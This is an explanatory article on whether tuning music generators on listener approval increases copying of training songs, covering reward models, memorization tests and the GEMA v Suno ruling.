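# Does optimizing music generators for listener approval push them toward memorized or derivative music?

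## What does it mean to tune a music generator on listener approval, and what counts as copying?

A music generator is a model that produces audio or notes from a text description, lyrics or some other input. Commercial services such as Suno and Udio turn a line of text into a finished song with vocals, while open models such as MusicGen, ACE-Step and DiffRhythm can be run on a user's own hardware. Developers train these models on large collections of existing recordings. Many then use preference tuning, which adjusts the trained generator to produce more of what listeners prefer, as judged by the listeners themselves or by a model that predicts their preferences. Some generators memorize parts of their training music and can reproduce them. If listeners also favor what sounds familiar, preference tuning might make generators reproduce memorized music more often.

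### From recordings to a generator

A second of digital audio holds tens of thousands of numbers, so most generators work on a compressed description of the sound. *A Tutorial on Generative Models for Music Audio* (Modrzejewski, Kurkowska and Herremans, 2026) gives the figures for MusicGen, which Meta released in 2023. MusicGen's codec, a program that compresses and restores audio, splits each second of sound into 50 frames. Four tokens represent each frame, and every token can take any of 2,048 values. A second of music therefore takes 200 tokens, and a thirty-second clip takes 6,000. The first token in each frame gives a rough version of the sound, and the other three correct it.

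Training adjusts the model to predict the next token in a real recording. Given a text description and the recording's tokens so far, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and training changes its parameters to make the token that actually came next more probable. To make a new piece, the generator draws tokens from these probabilities step by step, and the codec turns them back into sound.

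Another family of generators replaces tokens with latent vectors, which are lists of real numbers. In diffusion, developers add random noise to the vectors of a real recording and train the network to predict the noise. To generate music, the network starts from pure noise and removes it over many steps, working on the whole excerpt at once. Flow matching is similar, but the network learns which direction to move the vectors to get from noise to music. Several recent song generators combine the two families, using a token model to generate a plan of the song and a diffusion or flow model to render the audio.

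None of these objectives contains a term for originality. The error falls whenever the generator gets closer to its training recordings, whether it has learned how choruses usually go or stored one particular chorus. Memorization means storing enough of a training work to reproduce it.

### Tuning on approval

Google DeepMind made the first large attempt to tune a music generator on human choices. For *MusicRL*, Cideron, Girgin and colleagues (2024) put an existing generator, MusicLM, on a public website. Each prompt returned two 20-second clips, and the user could award a trophy to one of them. The team gave no instructions about what to listen for because they wanted to capture overall taste rather than judgments of particular attributes. After discarding choices by people who had not played both clips, they had 300,000 pairs.

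A trophy records a winner but no margin. To get a score for a single clip, the team trained a reward model, a model that gives each output one number, using a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1+\exp(-(r_A-r_B))}$$

Here $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the scores of the two clips. If clip A scores 1.5 and clip B scores 0.5, the gap is 1 and the formula gives 0.73, so A should win about 73 comparisons in 100. Equal scores give 50 in 100, and a gap of 3 gives about 95. Only the gap matters, so adding ten points to both scores changes nothing. Training adjusts the reward model to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible under the formula. One listener may have picked a clip for its crisp drums and another because the chorus recalled an old hit, but the score combines both reasons into one number.

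The generator then produces clips for a list of captions, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm raises the probability of the token choices that led to high scores. Cideron and colleagues used captions but no human recordings at this stage, although many of the captions came from a language model's descriptions of 150,000 popular songs. This kind of tuning can change how often the generator outputs a song already stored in it, but has almost no way to add a new one.

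Without some restraint, tuning would push the generator toward whatever the reward model overrates. Developers therefore subtract a KL penalty from the reward. The penalty grows as the tuned model's probabilities move away from those of the reference model, which is the generator as it was before tuning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for it. The reward model is accurate only for outputs like those it was trained on, and an unrestrained generator can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. Under the combined objective, the ideal tuned model is the reference model with each output's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. The penalty measures only distance from the reference model, so if that model already reproduces a song now and then, the tuned model can go on doing so at the same rate without increasing the penalty.

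Training too hard on a reward leads to over-optimization, where the score keeps rising while the thing it was meant to measure gets worse. On the users' reward, MusicRL reached that point in fewer than 2,000 training steps. Even before then, the score can rise more than approval does. Tuning lifted the average reward from −1.5 to above 1.5, and under the formula, a three-point gap means the tuned model's clip should win about 95 comparisons in 100. Human raters preferred the tuned model to the original in 74% of the comparisons that did not end in a tie. The difference between 95% and 74% is large, although the figures are not strictly comparable, since the raters were not the website's users and may not have heard the highest-scoring version.

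Direct preference optimization, or DPO, does not use a separate reward model. The developer takes pairs of outputs, one preferred and one rejected, and compares how probable each is under the model in training and under the reference model. Training raises the preferred output's probability relative to the rejected one's, and it has the largest effect on pairs that the model currently orders wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues prove that DPO has the same goal as the reward-plus-penalty objective, provided the Bradley-Terry formula describes how people choose. Diffusion models cannot compute the required probabilities directly, so their developers use the difference in denoising error between the two clips instead. In the standard recipe, the generator itself produces both clips, so the point about MusicRL's captions also applies to DPO. If a developer instead used a commercial recording as the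 preferred clip, training would directly raise the probability of that recording.

Such tuning is now common. Of the 25 song generators first released in 2025 and 2026 that Modrzejewski and colleagues tabulate, 11 report a preference or reinforcement stage. Suno and Udio have not published technical reports, and the table has no entry for either on this point. The approval often comes indirectly, through automatic judges. *Aligning Generative Music AI with Human Preferences* (Herremans and Roy, 2025) describes how the song generator DiffRhythm+ drew its preferences from several such judges, including SongEval, whose criteria include structural coherence and memorability. *TuneJury* (Kim, Lee and colleagues, 2026) presents a newer, openly released judge that scores a clip against its prompt and was trained on public A-versus-B votes, crowdsourced comparisons and expert ratings. A developer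 can tune against a judge like this without collecting any new votes.

### Degrees of likeness

"Copying" covers several different things, and an invented example helps to keep them apart. Suppose that a training set contains "Tin Lanterns", a slow ballad with a close-miked, breathy singer, a muffled piano, a seven-note chorus hook and a four-chord loop that thousands of other songs share. A generator's output could resemble it in any of these ways:

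1. Identical audio. The output is the recording itself. Because the codec loses a little detail, a generator could match every token of "Tin Lanterns" and still return a waveform that differs slightly from the original.
2. Near-identical audio. Anyone who knows the record recognizes the performance, but the piano is smeared, a word has changed or the ending comes early.
3. The same melody or lyrics in a new recording. A different voice sings the chorus of "Tin Lanterns" over guitars, in another key. The output copies the composition and leaves the recording alone, as a cover version does.
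4. A soundalike. The breathy voice and the muffled piano are there, but the tune and the words are new.
5. A merely conventional song. It is a slow ballad on the same four chords, and it resembles "Tin Lanterns" no more than it resembles a thousand others.

Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026) drew much the same distinctions in *Tracing Inputs, Verifying Outputs*, when they checked a generator of single-instrument parts for copies. Three of them listened to each suspicious output beside its nearest match in the training set. They distinguished reproduced recordings, compositions reproduced in a different timbre, and copied elements that were only incidental to the piece. Outputs that shared only commonplace material, such as a stock chord progression, did not count as memorization. In research on song generators, *Ghost in the Encoder* (2026) also treats imitating an artist as separate from replicating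 a song.

Two terms apply to more than one item on the list. Regurgitation is the output of a memorized work, whole or in recognizable part, so calling an output regurgitation is a claim about where the music came from. A derivative output closely follows an identifiable existing work without copying it exactly. Calling an output derivative is a claim only about likeness, not a legal finding. The re-sung chorus of "Tin Lanterns" is derivative whether or not the generator had memorized the song, and it is also regurgitation if the generator had. Likeness alone doesn't establish memorization because, as Kim and colleagues point out, a rhythm, a harmony or a playing style found in one training track may occur in many others.

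A copying rate, the share of outputs that reproduce a training work, therefore means little without the prompts and the test used to measure it. One test, modeled on a check by MusicGen's developers, flags a match only when at least 80% of the coarsest tokens are the same at the same positions. It might flag near-identical audio, but it almost certainly wouldn't flag the guitar version of "Tin Lanterns".

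### Sameness is a separate matter

Outputs can also resemble one another, which is easy to confuse with copying. In *MADlibs*, Keating, Schaffer and colleagues (2026) gave three generators 10,000 prompts under each of five prompting schemes and measured how far apart the resulting clips lay in a numerical space that represents how music sounds. The average distance between two clips was 0.33 for ACE-Step, 0.42 for MusicGen and 0.52 for DiffRhythm, compared with 0.61 for a set of human-made tracks. The generated clips tended to use common keys, such as C and G major, and piano, drums and bass. More varied prompts barely helped. A scheme with only 64 distinct prompts produced about the same spread of keys and instruments as one in which all 10,000 differed.

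The study did not compare outputs with training recordings, and it did not need to. A generator could produce the same agreeable piano piece repeatedly without copying any existing work. It could also copy without repeating itself. If it returned a different training song for each of a thousand prompts, its outputs would be as varied as the human music it copied, and a measure of diversity would not detect the copying. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* (2025), which presents a generator of written notes, points out that a model that only looks up training examples may still score perfectly on quality. Its test for memorization compares a generated melody with the two closest melodies in the training set. If the generated melody is very near one and clearly farther from the other, the model has probably reproduced the nearer one, whereas a stock melody would be near both.

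Preference tuning may well make outputs less diverse, as Modrzejewski and colleagues warn that it can, but it is not the only cause of sameness. ACE-Step 1.5, the least varied of the three generators, went through a reinforcement stage, but MusicGen, for which the tutorial lists no preference tuning, also falls well short of human variety. Classifier-free guidance, a common technique that pushes each generation step further toward the prompt than the trained model would go unaided, also contributes. Cideron, Agostinelli and colleagues (2025) report in *Diversity-Rewarded CFG Distillation* that it limits originality and diversity across outputs. So finding that tuned generators sound alike would not settle whether they copy.

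### The claim, link by link

The claim that tuning for approval pushes generators toward copies joins four propositions, and each can fail while the others hold.

1. The generator has memorized works. If it has stored nothing in reproducible form, tuning has no copies to bring out, however much listeners might have liked them.
2. Listeners prefer what is familiar. "Familiar" has two senses here. Someone may like a chorus because they have heard that very chorus before, or because it does what choruses in the genre usually do. A taste for the usual, or for typicality (how probable a piece is under a model of existing music), favors the conventional ballad at least as much as "Tin Lanterns".
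3. The reward picks that preference up. Raters who compare two unknown clips may never meet a song they recognize, and then their choices contain no information about recognition for a reward model to learn.
4. Optimization raises the copying rate. Even a reward that favors memorized songs may favor thousands of new ones just as much, in which case the share of copies stays where it was. The KL penalty may also hold the tuned model so close to the reference model that the change is too small to measure.

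If the two middle links failed, the argument would be weaker, but its conclusion could still be true. Memorized recordings are often professional productions, so a reward for clean sound could favor them even if no listener cared about familiarity.

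## How often do music generators reproduce the recordings they were trained on?

Music generators do store some of their training material, so the first step in the argument is at least partly right, but it is harder to establish how often they reproduce it. When researchers gave normally trained generators ordinary text descriptions, they found copies in between zero and about one in a thousand outputs. Generators copy more readily when the prompt includes something specific to one song, such as its lyrics or accompaniment. Most of the tests would miss a memorized tune in a new arrangement, and nearly all examined models without preference tuning. The published rates are therefore a rough baseline for studying what tuning changes.

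### How the tests work

In token matching, the tester gives the generator the first few seconds of a training recording as tokens, lets it continue, and compares the continuation with the original. The generator takes the most probable token at each step instead of drawing at random, so a well-memorized passage has a good chance of appearing. In MusicGen, five seconds of the coarsest token stream is 250 tokens. An exact match requires all 250 to agree, and the 80% rule requires 200. Because each token has to agree at its own position, a copy of "Tin Lanterns" that ran a fiftieth of a second late could fail even though nobody would hear the difference. Token matching therefore catches little besides identical audio and some near-identical audio.

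MusicLM's developers added a looser test, because different tokens can stand for nearly the same sound. They counted how often each token occurred in the two passages and measured how much one set of counts would have to change to match the other, with swaps between similar-sounding tokens counting as small changes. They set the threshold so that fewer than 1 in 10,000 deliberately mismatched pairs would pass. The test ignores order, so two passages that use the same sounds in a different sequence could match.

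Spectrogram comparison uses a grid that shows how much energy each frequency band of a sound holds at each moment. In *Generation or Replication*, Bralios, Wichern and colleagues (2023) used a coarse grid of 16 bands and 107 time steps for ten-second clips. They compared clips by the cosine similarity of their grids, which is highest when the two sets of values are proportional. Some sounds resemble almost everything, so the team subtracted from each score half of the clip's average similarity to its five nearest neighbors in an unrelated collection. The method finds near-identical audio as long as the events fall at the same times. It would miss the re-sung chorus of "Tin Lanterns" because a later start moves the energy along the grid and a new key moves it up or down.

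Many developers instead measure the distance between audio embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a clip, and clips that the network treats as similar get similar lists. The usual choice is CLAP, a network trained on recordings paired with text descriptions. Clips that fit the same description tend to get similar embeddings, so a slow ballad with a breathy singer and a muffled piano will usually score as similar to "Tin Lanterns". Such soundalikes can make the real copies hard to find among the high scores, while a cover with different instruments may score low.

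Song-recognition apps use audio fingerprinting. Typically, the software picks out the strongest points in a spectrogram and looks up their pattern in a database. The pattern survives noise and compression, so a few seconds of a recording are enough to identify it. A new performance puts the points in different places, so fingerprinting should catch reused audio but miss the same melody in a new recording. Bralios and colleagues list fingerprinting among the methods still to try, and none of the studies of music generators described here used it on the generated music.

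Cover-song matching, also called version identification, looks for a shared composition. Developers train a network on different recordings of the same songs so that it represents versions of one song similarly, even when the singer, key and instruments change. Cover-song matching is the only one of these methods designed to detect "Tin Lanterns" over guitars. Songs that share only a stock chord progression can also score high, so someone has to listen to the matches.

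With written notes the comparison is simpler. *PhraseVAE and PhraseLDM* uses

$$\text{similarity} = 1 - \text{WER}$$

where WER, the word error rate from speech recognition, is the number of notes one would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one melody into the other, divided by the length of the melody. If a generator changed one note of the seven-note hook in "Tin Lanterns", the error rate would be 1/7 and the similarity about 0.86. That makes altered tunes easy to find, but the recording plays no part in the score.

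### Early tests: continuing a training recording

Developers ran the first large tests in 2023. In *MusicLM* (2023), Google's team drew random examples from a training set of five million clips, gave the model up to ten seconds of each, and had it generate the next five seconds. Fewer than 0.2% of the continuations matched exactly, even with the longest openings. A looser test found matches for about 1% of the examples, and longer openings produced more matches.

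The closest of these matches were monotonous. The team measured variety as entropy, which was 4.6 bits for an average five-second passage and 1.0 bit for the closest matches. An entropy of 4.6 bits is equivalent to using about 24 different tokens equally often, and 1.0 bit is equivalent to using two. A held chord or a steady beat could have entropy that low, so a match between such passages is weak evidence that the model stored a song. The test also covered only the stage of MusicLM that plans the music. A later stage turns the plan into audio and adds variation, so two passages with identical plans could still sound different.

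*Simple and Controllable Music Generation* (Copet, Kreuk and colleagues, 2023) reports a similar test on three sizes of MusicGen. The researchers gave each model the text descriptions and openings, of varying length, from 20,000 training excerpts. They then counted how often the next five seconds it generated matched the original exactly or at the 80% level. *Watermarking Training Data of Music Generation Models* (Epple, Shilov and colleagues, 2024) summarizes the result as evidence of both exact and partial memorization.

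Neither model had been tuned on listener preferences. The MusicLM test came a year before Cideron and colleagues tuned that model on listeners' choices, and the published description of MusicGen's training includes only next-token prediction.

These percentages are the share of training excerpts that a model continues correctly when given the beginning, not the share of generated songs that are copies. Few users of text-to-music services prompt a model this way. The tests can also miss copies because they compare each continuation only with the song it started from, so a generator that drifted from one training song into another would pass. Kim and colleagues reviewed six published memorization tests of music generators and found that only three searched the training set for matches.

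### Searching the training set

Bralios and colleagues searched for copies of training clips in the output of TANGO, a diffusion model that generates general sounds from text, such as speech, sneezes and snoring, rather than music. TANGO was trained on about 45,000 captioned clips. The team generated one clip from each caption and looked for the nearest training clip in two ways, by comparing spectrograms and by comparing CLAP embeddings. They set the similarity thresholds so that each method flagged 2,278 outputs, then inspected the flagged pairs by hand. They counted a pair as a copy only if both clips contained a nearly identical complex pattern, which ruled out steady noise and constant tones.

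Each method found around a dozen potential copies, and the team estimated an overall rate of about 5 to 10 per 10,000 training samples. This is the clearest rate available for text prompts alone. TANGO's training had no preference stage. It is uncertain whether the rate applies to music, because a ten-second recording of snoring contains far less to reproduce than a song does.

Stability AI ran the best-known searches for memorized music. *Long-Form Music Generation with Latent Diffusion* (Evans, Zukowski and colleagues, 2024) describes the search on Stable Audio 2. The researchers first used CLAP to look for recordings that appeared more than once among the 806,284 training files, on the theory that a model is most likely to memorize repeated recordings, and found 5,566. They prompted the model with the descriptions of those recordings and with 586 descriptions from an outside dataset. They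 then listened to the 50 outputs that CLAP rated closest to the training data and heard no copies.

In *Stable Audio Open*, Evans, Parker and colleagues (2024), from the same company, repeated the procedure on a model trained on Creative Commons audio. They found 3,693 repeated recordings from the sound library Freesound and 856 from the Free Music Archive. They used prompts from these recordings and another 11,000 drawn at random from the training set, and again listened to the 50 closest outputs. The only close likenesses were simple, well-defined sounds such as a storm or a 1,000-hertz tone. The model produces at most 47 seconds of audio. It also cannot sing intelligible words, so listeners could not rely on lyrics, one of the easiest ways to recognize a copied song. Neither Stable Audio model's published training includes preference tuning.

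*YuE* (2025), which presents an open model that generates full songs with vocals, used a more suitable detector and more demanding prompts. The developers generated 1,200 songs by giving the model 30 seconds of a training song and its original lyrics. They then compared the results with 1,200 training songs using ByteCover2, a cover-matching network. The highest 1% of the similarity scores were well below those for Covers80, a collection of songs paired with real covers, and were moderate even compared with those for GTZAN, a collection of excerpts from different genres. The developers noticed some short repeated motifs, mostly drum loops, but concluded that the model was not copying extensively. They don't mention preference tuning in the analysis.

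Its results are still compatible with a good deal of copying. Comparing all 1,200 generated songs with all 1,200 training songs gives 1.44 million pairs, and the study examined the top 1% of scores, or 14,400 pairs. Only 1,200 pairs match a generated song with the song that prompted it, so even if all of them were copies, they would make up only a twelfth of that top 1%. The study also set no threshold for what counts as a copy and reported no count of copies. According to *Ghost in the Encoder*, Roh and colleagues later showed that YuE could replicate songs when given their original lyrics.

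### How many copies the detectors miss

For a long time, nobody had a set of confirmed copies for testing detectors. Kim and colleagues assembled one in 2026 using MixAudio, their generator of single-instrument parts. For each part, a user supplies a one- or two-second audio prompt and may add a mix of the song's other instruments as context. The team generated 994 parts, half with inputs from songs outside the training data and half with exact inputs from training. Four automatic searches flagged 171 parts, and the listening panel confirmed 32 as reproductions.

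The team's own cover matcher, musicDNA, had flagged 29 of the 32. CLEWS, another cover matcher, had flagged 22, and CLAP had flagged one. The two token tests did no better than CLAP. The 80% rule flagged four parts, all unrelated to their supposed sources, and the looser MusicLM-style test flagged one real copy and 33 unrelated parts.

This matters most for Stable Audio, because listeners heard only the outputs that CLAP ranked highest. If Stable Audio Open copied at TANGO's rate, its 11,000 random prompts would have produced between 5 and 11 copies, and listeners would have caught one only if CLAP had ranked it among the top 50. That is possible, since CLAP does find some copies. When Bralios and colleagues trained a version of TANGO on just 5,000 clips and checked 178 flagged pairs per method, they confirmed 28 copies among the pairs flagged by CLAP and 31 among those flagged by spectrogram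 comparison. But only two copies appeared on both lists, so each method missed nearly everything the other found, and there were probably more copies that both missed.

The MixAudio comparison has weaknesses too. Of the 32 copies, 31 arose because the catalog held the same recording twice, so the team cut the prompt from one entry and the search found the other. The model may have been following its prompt, and listeners cannot hear the difference between that and memory. None of the 32 was a melody reproduced with a different instrument, so the comparison did not test the cover matchers on the case they were designed for. The listeners had co-written the study, and a copy that all four searches missed could not count against any of them. The token tests were also at a disadvantage because they were designed for continuations, where the two passages line up from the start.

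Excluding the duplicates, the audit found that one of 994 parts reproduced a training recording that nobody had supplied as input. The published account of MixAudio mentions no preference tuning.

### What makes copying more likely

Copying is much more common when a model is trained on a small set of recordings, repeated many times. Bralios and colleagues trained one version of TANGO on only 1,000 clips, and more than 90% of its outputs were almost identical to training clips. With 5,000 clips, the two methods together confirmed 57 copies, or about 1% of the outputs. With the full 45,000, the rate fell below 0.1%. All three versions went through the same number of training steps, so a clip in the smallest set came up about 45 times as often as a clip in the full one. The experiment therefore cannot separate the effect of dataset size from the effect of repetition.

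Commercial generators learn from far larger collections, which should make them less likely to reproduce most songs. But even they normally train on the same recording more than once. MusicGen's published settings imply about 80 passes over its 20,000 hours of music. A hit that also appears on compilations, in remastered editions and in fan uploads would be repeated even more often.

One would then expect duplicated recordings to supply most of the copies. Research on text and image models supports this, but the evidence from audio is mixed. Bralios and colleagues found 257 clips in TANGO's training data that belonged to 88 groups of duplicates, and saw none of them in the outputs. The Stable Audio teams aimed their prompts at repeated recordings and found no copies, but their detector may have missed some. Most of those recordings probably occurred only a few times, so the results are weak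 evidence about a song that occurs hundreds of times.

Epple and colleagues tested repetition more directly by hiding watermarks, such as a steady 440-hertz tone, in the training data. They further trained the smallest MusicGen on about 4,000 ten-second clips, half of them watermarked, using ordinary next-token prediction and no preference tuning. They then gave this model and an otherwise identical model trained without the watermark the same 200 watermarked openings to continue, and scored the results with a watermark detector. By chance, the first model's output would score higher 50% of the time. It scored higher 78% of the time with the 440-hertz tone and 71% of the time with a 10-hertz tone, which is too low for people to hear.

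When only a tenth of the clips carried the 440-hertz tone, the figure dropped to 68%. It fell to 51% when the team prompted the model with an 880-hertz tone instead, so the model had learned that particular tone rather than a general habit of continuing tones. AudioSeal, a more sophisticated watermark, left no trace after a single application (49%), probably because MusicGen's codec had removed most of it before it reached the generator. The experiment shows that repeated material leaves audible or measurable traces, but it does not give a copying rate for songs, because a tone shared by thousands of clips is very different from a song that occurs once.

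Copying depends as much on the prompt as on the training data. A prompt can fit thousands of recordings, like "a slow ballad with a breathy singer," or only one, like the lyrics of "Tin Lanterns." When Copet and colleagues were developing a version of MusicGen that follows a given melody, they first gave it a full record of which pitches sounded at each moment, and the model often rebuilt the original recording. They solved the problem by keeping only the strongest pitch at each step, which gave the model less information about the original. Kim and colleagues found a similar effect when they retested their single clear case of unprompted copying. The copy reappeared in all eight new attempts with the original inputs, but in none when the accompanying instruments were left out.

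Lyrics are an especially precise prompt. *Ghost in the Encoder* tested the song generator ACE-Step 1.5 on the lyrics of 2,000 popular songs by 100 artists, with the artists' own names disguised. The team trained a simple classifier on the activations of the lyric encoder, the part of the model that turns words into numbers. It identified the right artist for 34% of the songs, compared with 8.5% for a classifier that only counted words and 1% for guessing. The difference held within genres, so the classifier was not just recognizing genre. Some of the information also carried over into the generated audio. A classifier identified the artist from the sound of 11% of the generated songs, compared with 45% of the original recordings.

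To check for copied songs as well as imitated style, the team ran a cover matcher that ranked all 2,000 originals by their similarity to each generated song. The song that supplied the lyrics ranked in the top ten 2.2% of the time, compared with 0.5% by chance. When ACE-Step's language model also wrote a description of the song from the lyrics, the figure rose to 5.5%. In informal listening, the best matches resembled the originals in melody and structure but often had the wrong kind of voice, which fits the third degree of likeness, a new recording of an old composition. A top-ten ranking doesn't prove copying, though, and part of the resemblance may come from the shared lyrics, which set the number of syllables in each line. The team also could not confirm that any of the 2,000 songs were among the 1.8 million in ACE-Step's undocumented training set.

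Of the models in these studies, only ACE-Step 1.5 is known to have had a reinforcement learning stage, and *Ghost in the Encoder* does not specify whether the fast "turbo" version it tested had one. The paper has no untuned version for comparison, so its results cannot show whether tuning made copying more or less likely. Some commercial services block well-known lyrics, but researchers have found that these filters can fail.

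### What "none found" can mean

A search that finds no copies shows only that a particular detector found none in the music generated from particular prompts. Modrzejewski and colleagues warn against treating such a result as proof that a model can never reproduce protected music, and they note that few developers measure memorization. The result also depends on the generation settings, because a developer can steer a diffusion model away from memorized clips while it generates, as *Mitigating data replication in text-to-audio generative diffusion models through anti-memorization guidance* (2025) proposes.

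Memorization can be easier to detect when a model is given several attempts at each prompt. In one experiment, Epple and colleagues planted a tone in the training data that changed pitch after five seconds, and prompted the model with only the first five. To produce the second pitch, the model had to remember it. With one continuation per prompt, the detector ranked the marked model's output higher 57% of the time. When the team generated 20 continuations and kept the highest-scoring one, this rose to 73%. Most of the searches for copied music generated only one output per prompt, so they would usually have missed a song that the model reproduces once in fifty attempts.

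A rights holder can pick a few famous songs, supply their lyrics and listen for the tune, rather than sampling thousands of random descriptions as a developer might. In July 2026, a Munich court held that versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model had memorized six compositions and reproduced them in their outputs. The judgment is not yet final.

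## What have the copyright cases shown about copying by commercial music generators?

The strongest public evidence that a commercial generator can reproduce well-known songs comes from the German case *GEMA v Suno*. Munich Regional Court I (2026) compared six hits with tracks Suno had generated from their lyrics, and found the originals recognizable in all six. The case is much weaker evidence of how often Suno copies, because the people who entered the prompts were looking for copies and chose which ones to show. American record labels have made similar accusations in their case against Suno, but they aren't asking the court to rule that any particular output is an illegal copy. Neither case compares a generator before and after preference tuning.

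### Two copyrights in one song

A song usually has two copyrights. One protects the composition (the music and any words) and usually belongs to songwriters and publishers. The other protects a particular recording and usually belongs to a record label. If a generator re-sang the chorus of "Tin Lanterns" over guitars, the songwriter might have a case, but the label probably wouldn't.

Under section 114(b) of the US Copyright Act, the owner of a recording cannot stop anyone from imitating it, however closely, as long as the new recording consists entirely of independently recorded sounds. A tribute band could match every breath and every muffled piano note of "Tin Lanterns" without infringing the recording, although it would still need a license for the song.

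Near-identical audio from a generator is harder to classify. Suno could argue that its model synthesizes every sound from scratch, and a label could respond that rebuilding a stored performance does not produce an independent recording. Congress wrote the rule with human performers in mind, and its wording does not resolve the question.

Copyright does not protect a style or a singer's voice either. Performers who object to an imitation have to rely on other laws, such as the rights that some US states give people over their identity. In *Midler v. Ford* (1988), a federal appeals court let Bette Midler sue over a car commercial in which one of her former backing singers imitated her, even though the advertising agency had permission to use the song. A generator's ability to imitate a singer does not show that it has memorized any of her songs.

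German law similarly distinguishes songs from recordings, and GEMA sued only over the music, not the lyrics or the recordings. It played the recordings in court only to show how the songs went. The Munich case therefore concerns the third degree of likeness, an existing composition in a new recording.

### Six songs and 338 prompts

GEMA licenses music in Germany on behalf of composers, lyricists and publishers. Its case against Suno covered five whole songs and the chorus of a sixth, "Mambo No. 5". Nobody disputed that Suno had trained on all of them. Suno had taken the recordings from YouTube, bypassing a technical barrier against downloading, and added them to a training set of millions of complete recordings. It had also linked the recordings to text such as title, genre and lyrics.

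GEMA's staff and lawyers prompted Suno with a song's original lyrics, its title and a few words about style, but specified no melody, harmony, rhythm or arrangement. They entered the same prompt repeatedly, using versions 3.5 and 4 of Suno's model. Suno returns two tracks each time.

| Song | Style entered | Identical prompts | Tracks, at two per prompt |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| "Atemlos durch die Nacht" | Schlager (German pop) | 176 | 352 |
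| "Big in Japan" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 124 | 248 |
| "Daddy Cool" | 70s, disco, electronic, soul, funk | 14 | 28 |
| "Forever Young" | 80s, synth pop, male voices | 12 | 24 |
| "Rasputin" | Disco, late 70s | 8 | 16 |
| "Mambo No. 5" (chorus) | Latino pop | 4 | 8 |

From these 676 or so tracks, GEMA gave the court six, one for each song.

Suno argued that GEMA had provoked the similarities with thousands of complex prompts over several months. The court rejected this as false. GEMA had entered 3,779 prompts in all, but only 338 of them concerned the six songs, and the prompts for each song were identical.

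Before the full judgment was public, the American forensic musicologist McBrearty (2026) raised three doubts about GEMA's evidence in *The GEMA v Suno Verdict dropped today. So many questions*. The first was that a detailed style description could steer a model toward a melody without naming a note, but the descriptions turned out to be a few ordinary genre words. The second was that GEMA might have built each attempt on the best result so far, but the court treated each attempt as an independent run. The third, about how GEMA chose the tracks it submitted, remains serious.

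### What the judges heard

The judges listened to the originals and the Suno tracks in court and compared transcriptions. They considered themselves average listeners and refused Suno's request for a court-appointed expert, although both sides had submitted reports from their own musicologists. They asked whether creative elements of the original were recognizable in the new track, which was possible even if many details differed.

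"Forever Young" was one of the closest matches. The judges found only one changed note in the main verse melody, and they thought a listener would barely notice it. Suno's track also had some different chords, a doubled beat and no trumpet solo near the end. Suno's version of "Atemlos durch die Nacht" had the same key, tempo and four-part structure as the original, and an almost identical chorus melody. In "Big in Japan", the verse matched the original nearly note for note, but the synthesizer riffs were simpler.

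The other three resembled the originals less closely. Suno's "Daddy Cool" kept the exchange between the lead singer and the choir, but it simplified the bass riff and replaced the funk guitar with a keyboard. The chorus of its "Rasputin" had the original rhythm, but the melody sounded like a lower harmony part to the original melody. Suno's version of "Mambo No. 5" kept the repeated vocal phrase and the alternating bass, although some notes were a semitone flat.

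GEMA's account of the case, *Court rules in favour of music creators*, describes Suno's tracks as so similar to the originals that they are indistinguishable. The court found less similarity, repeatedly describing simplified versions with missing parts and altered chords. All six tracks were new performances, so cover-song matching might have caught them, but most published tests of music generators would not have.

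"Rasputin" also shows how hard it can be to trace a melody to its source. Part of its verse closely resembles a Turkish folk song, "Kâtibim", so Suno's model could have learned that part from other recordings. However, the folk song does not have the chorus of "Rasputin", and Suno's track combined the verse and chorus in the same way as "Rasputin". The court relied on that combination.

### From likeness to memorization

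The court inferred memorization from the model's training data, prompts and outputs, without anyone examining its parameters for the songs. Suno had trained the model on the six songs, and it produced long and complex passages from them even though the prompts did not specify the music. The judges considered the similarity too great to be a coincidence, and Suno had not suggested that it was one. They concluded that the parameters must contain the songs in a form the model can reproduce.

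The inference depends on how much the lyrics determine the music. Suno argued that the words dictate the number of syllables and the stresses, and therefore much of the rhythm and melodic contour. The court accepted that a melody has to fit its words, but pointed out that the same words can fit many melodies, keys, chords and tempos. The court has the better argument on melody, because nothing in the lyrics of "Forever Young" would lead a songwriter who had never heard it to the same sequence of notes.

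The lyrics also identify the song. Suno told the court that a training set can contain several versions of the same work, which strengthens the connection the model learns between the work's title, genre and lyrics and its musical properties, such as key and rhythm. If a user enters those details, especially ones that are rare in the training set, the output tends to have similar properties. Suno described this as a statistical pattern, distinct from a stored copy. But if a song's lyrics reliably make its melody more likely, and the melody is not in the prompt, then the model's parameters must hold information about that melody. The process Suno described is therefore one way a model could memorize a song.

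The court also cited *Bob's Confetti* (2025), in which Roh and colleagues prompted generators with nonsense lyrics that imitated the sound and rhyme of real ones. Suno's model still produced music that closely resembled the corresponding songs. Apparently, lyrics that sound like a song's words can lead a model to produce similar music even if they don't keep the meaning.

Suno's other main objection was that its parameters are too small to hold even 1% of the training data. The court replied that GEMA only needed to show that the model had memorized six songs. The size limit means the model can't store all of its training data, but it could still store many hits. Suno has said in its US case that it trained on tens of millions of recordings, and even a ten-thousandth of that would be thousands of songs.

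McBrearty raised the objection that two songs can resemble each other because they use the same common phrases. These six are also fairly simple songs that other musicians have often covered, so a session player who had never heard the original record might still know its riffs. He still found the three pairs he examined closer than shared style could easily explain, because so many ordinary phrases came in the same order and on the same words. The existence of covers doesn't rule out memorization either. A model that learned "Forever Young" from ten cover versions would still have memorized the composition, even if the original recording was not in its training data.

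McBrearty also compared the chords. At one point in "Daddy Cool", the original has a C minor chord and Suno's version has C7, which he considered the more expected choice. The model may have memorized the melody well but not the harmony, and filled the gap with the chord that usually comes next. A generator biased toward typical music would also be expected to make this change. But ordinary training already favors common chords, so the substitution is not evidence of preference tuning. "Forever Young" provides a counterexample, because a minor chord leans toward major in Suno's version, which McBrearty thought would sound jarring to anyone who knew the song.

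Other courts may not follow Munich's reasoning about what a model contains. PPC Land, a marketing news site, reports that the High Court of England and Wales found in November 2025 that the image generator Stable Diffusion does not store copies of its training images. The two cases involved different models and different evidence, so both findings could be right. For measuring copying, what a model can output matters more than whether its parameters legally contain copies, and Suno's model could produce recognizable versions of these songs.

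### How rare were the copies?

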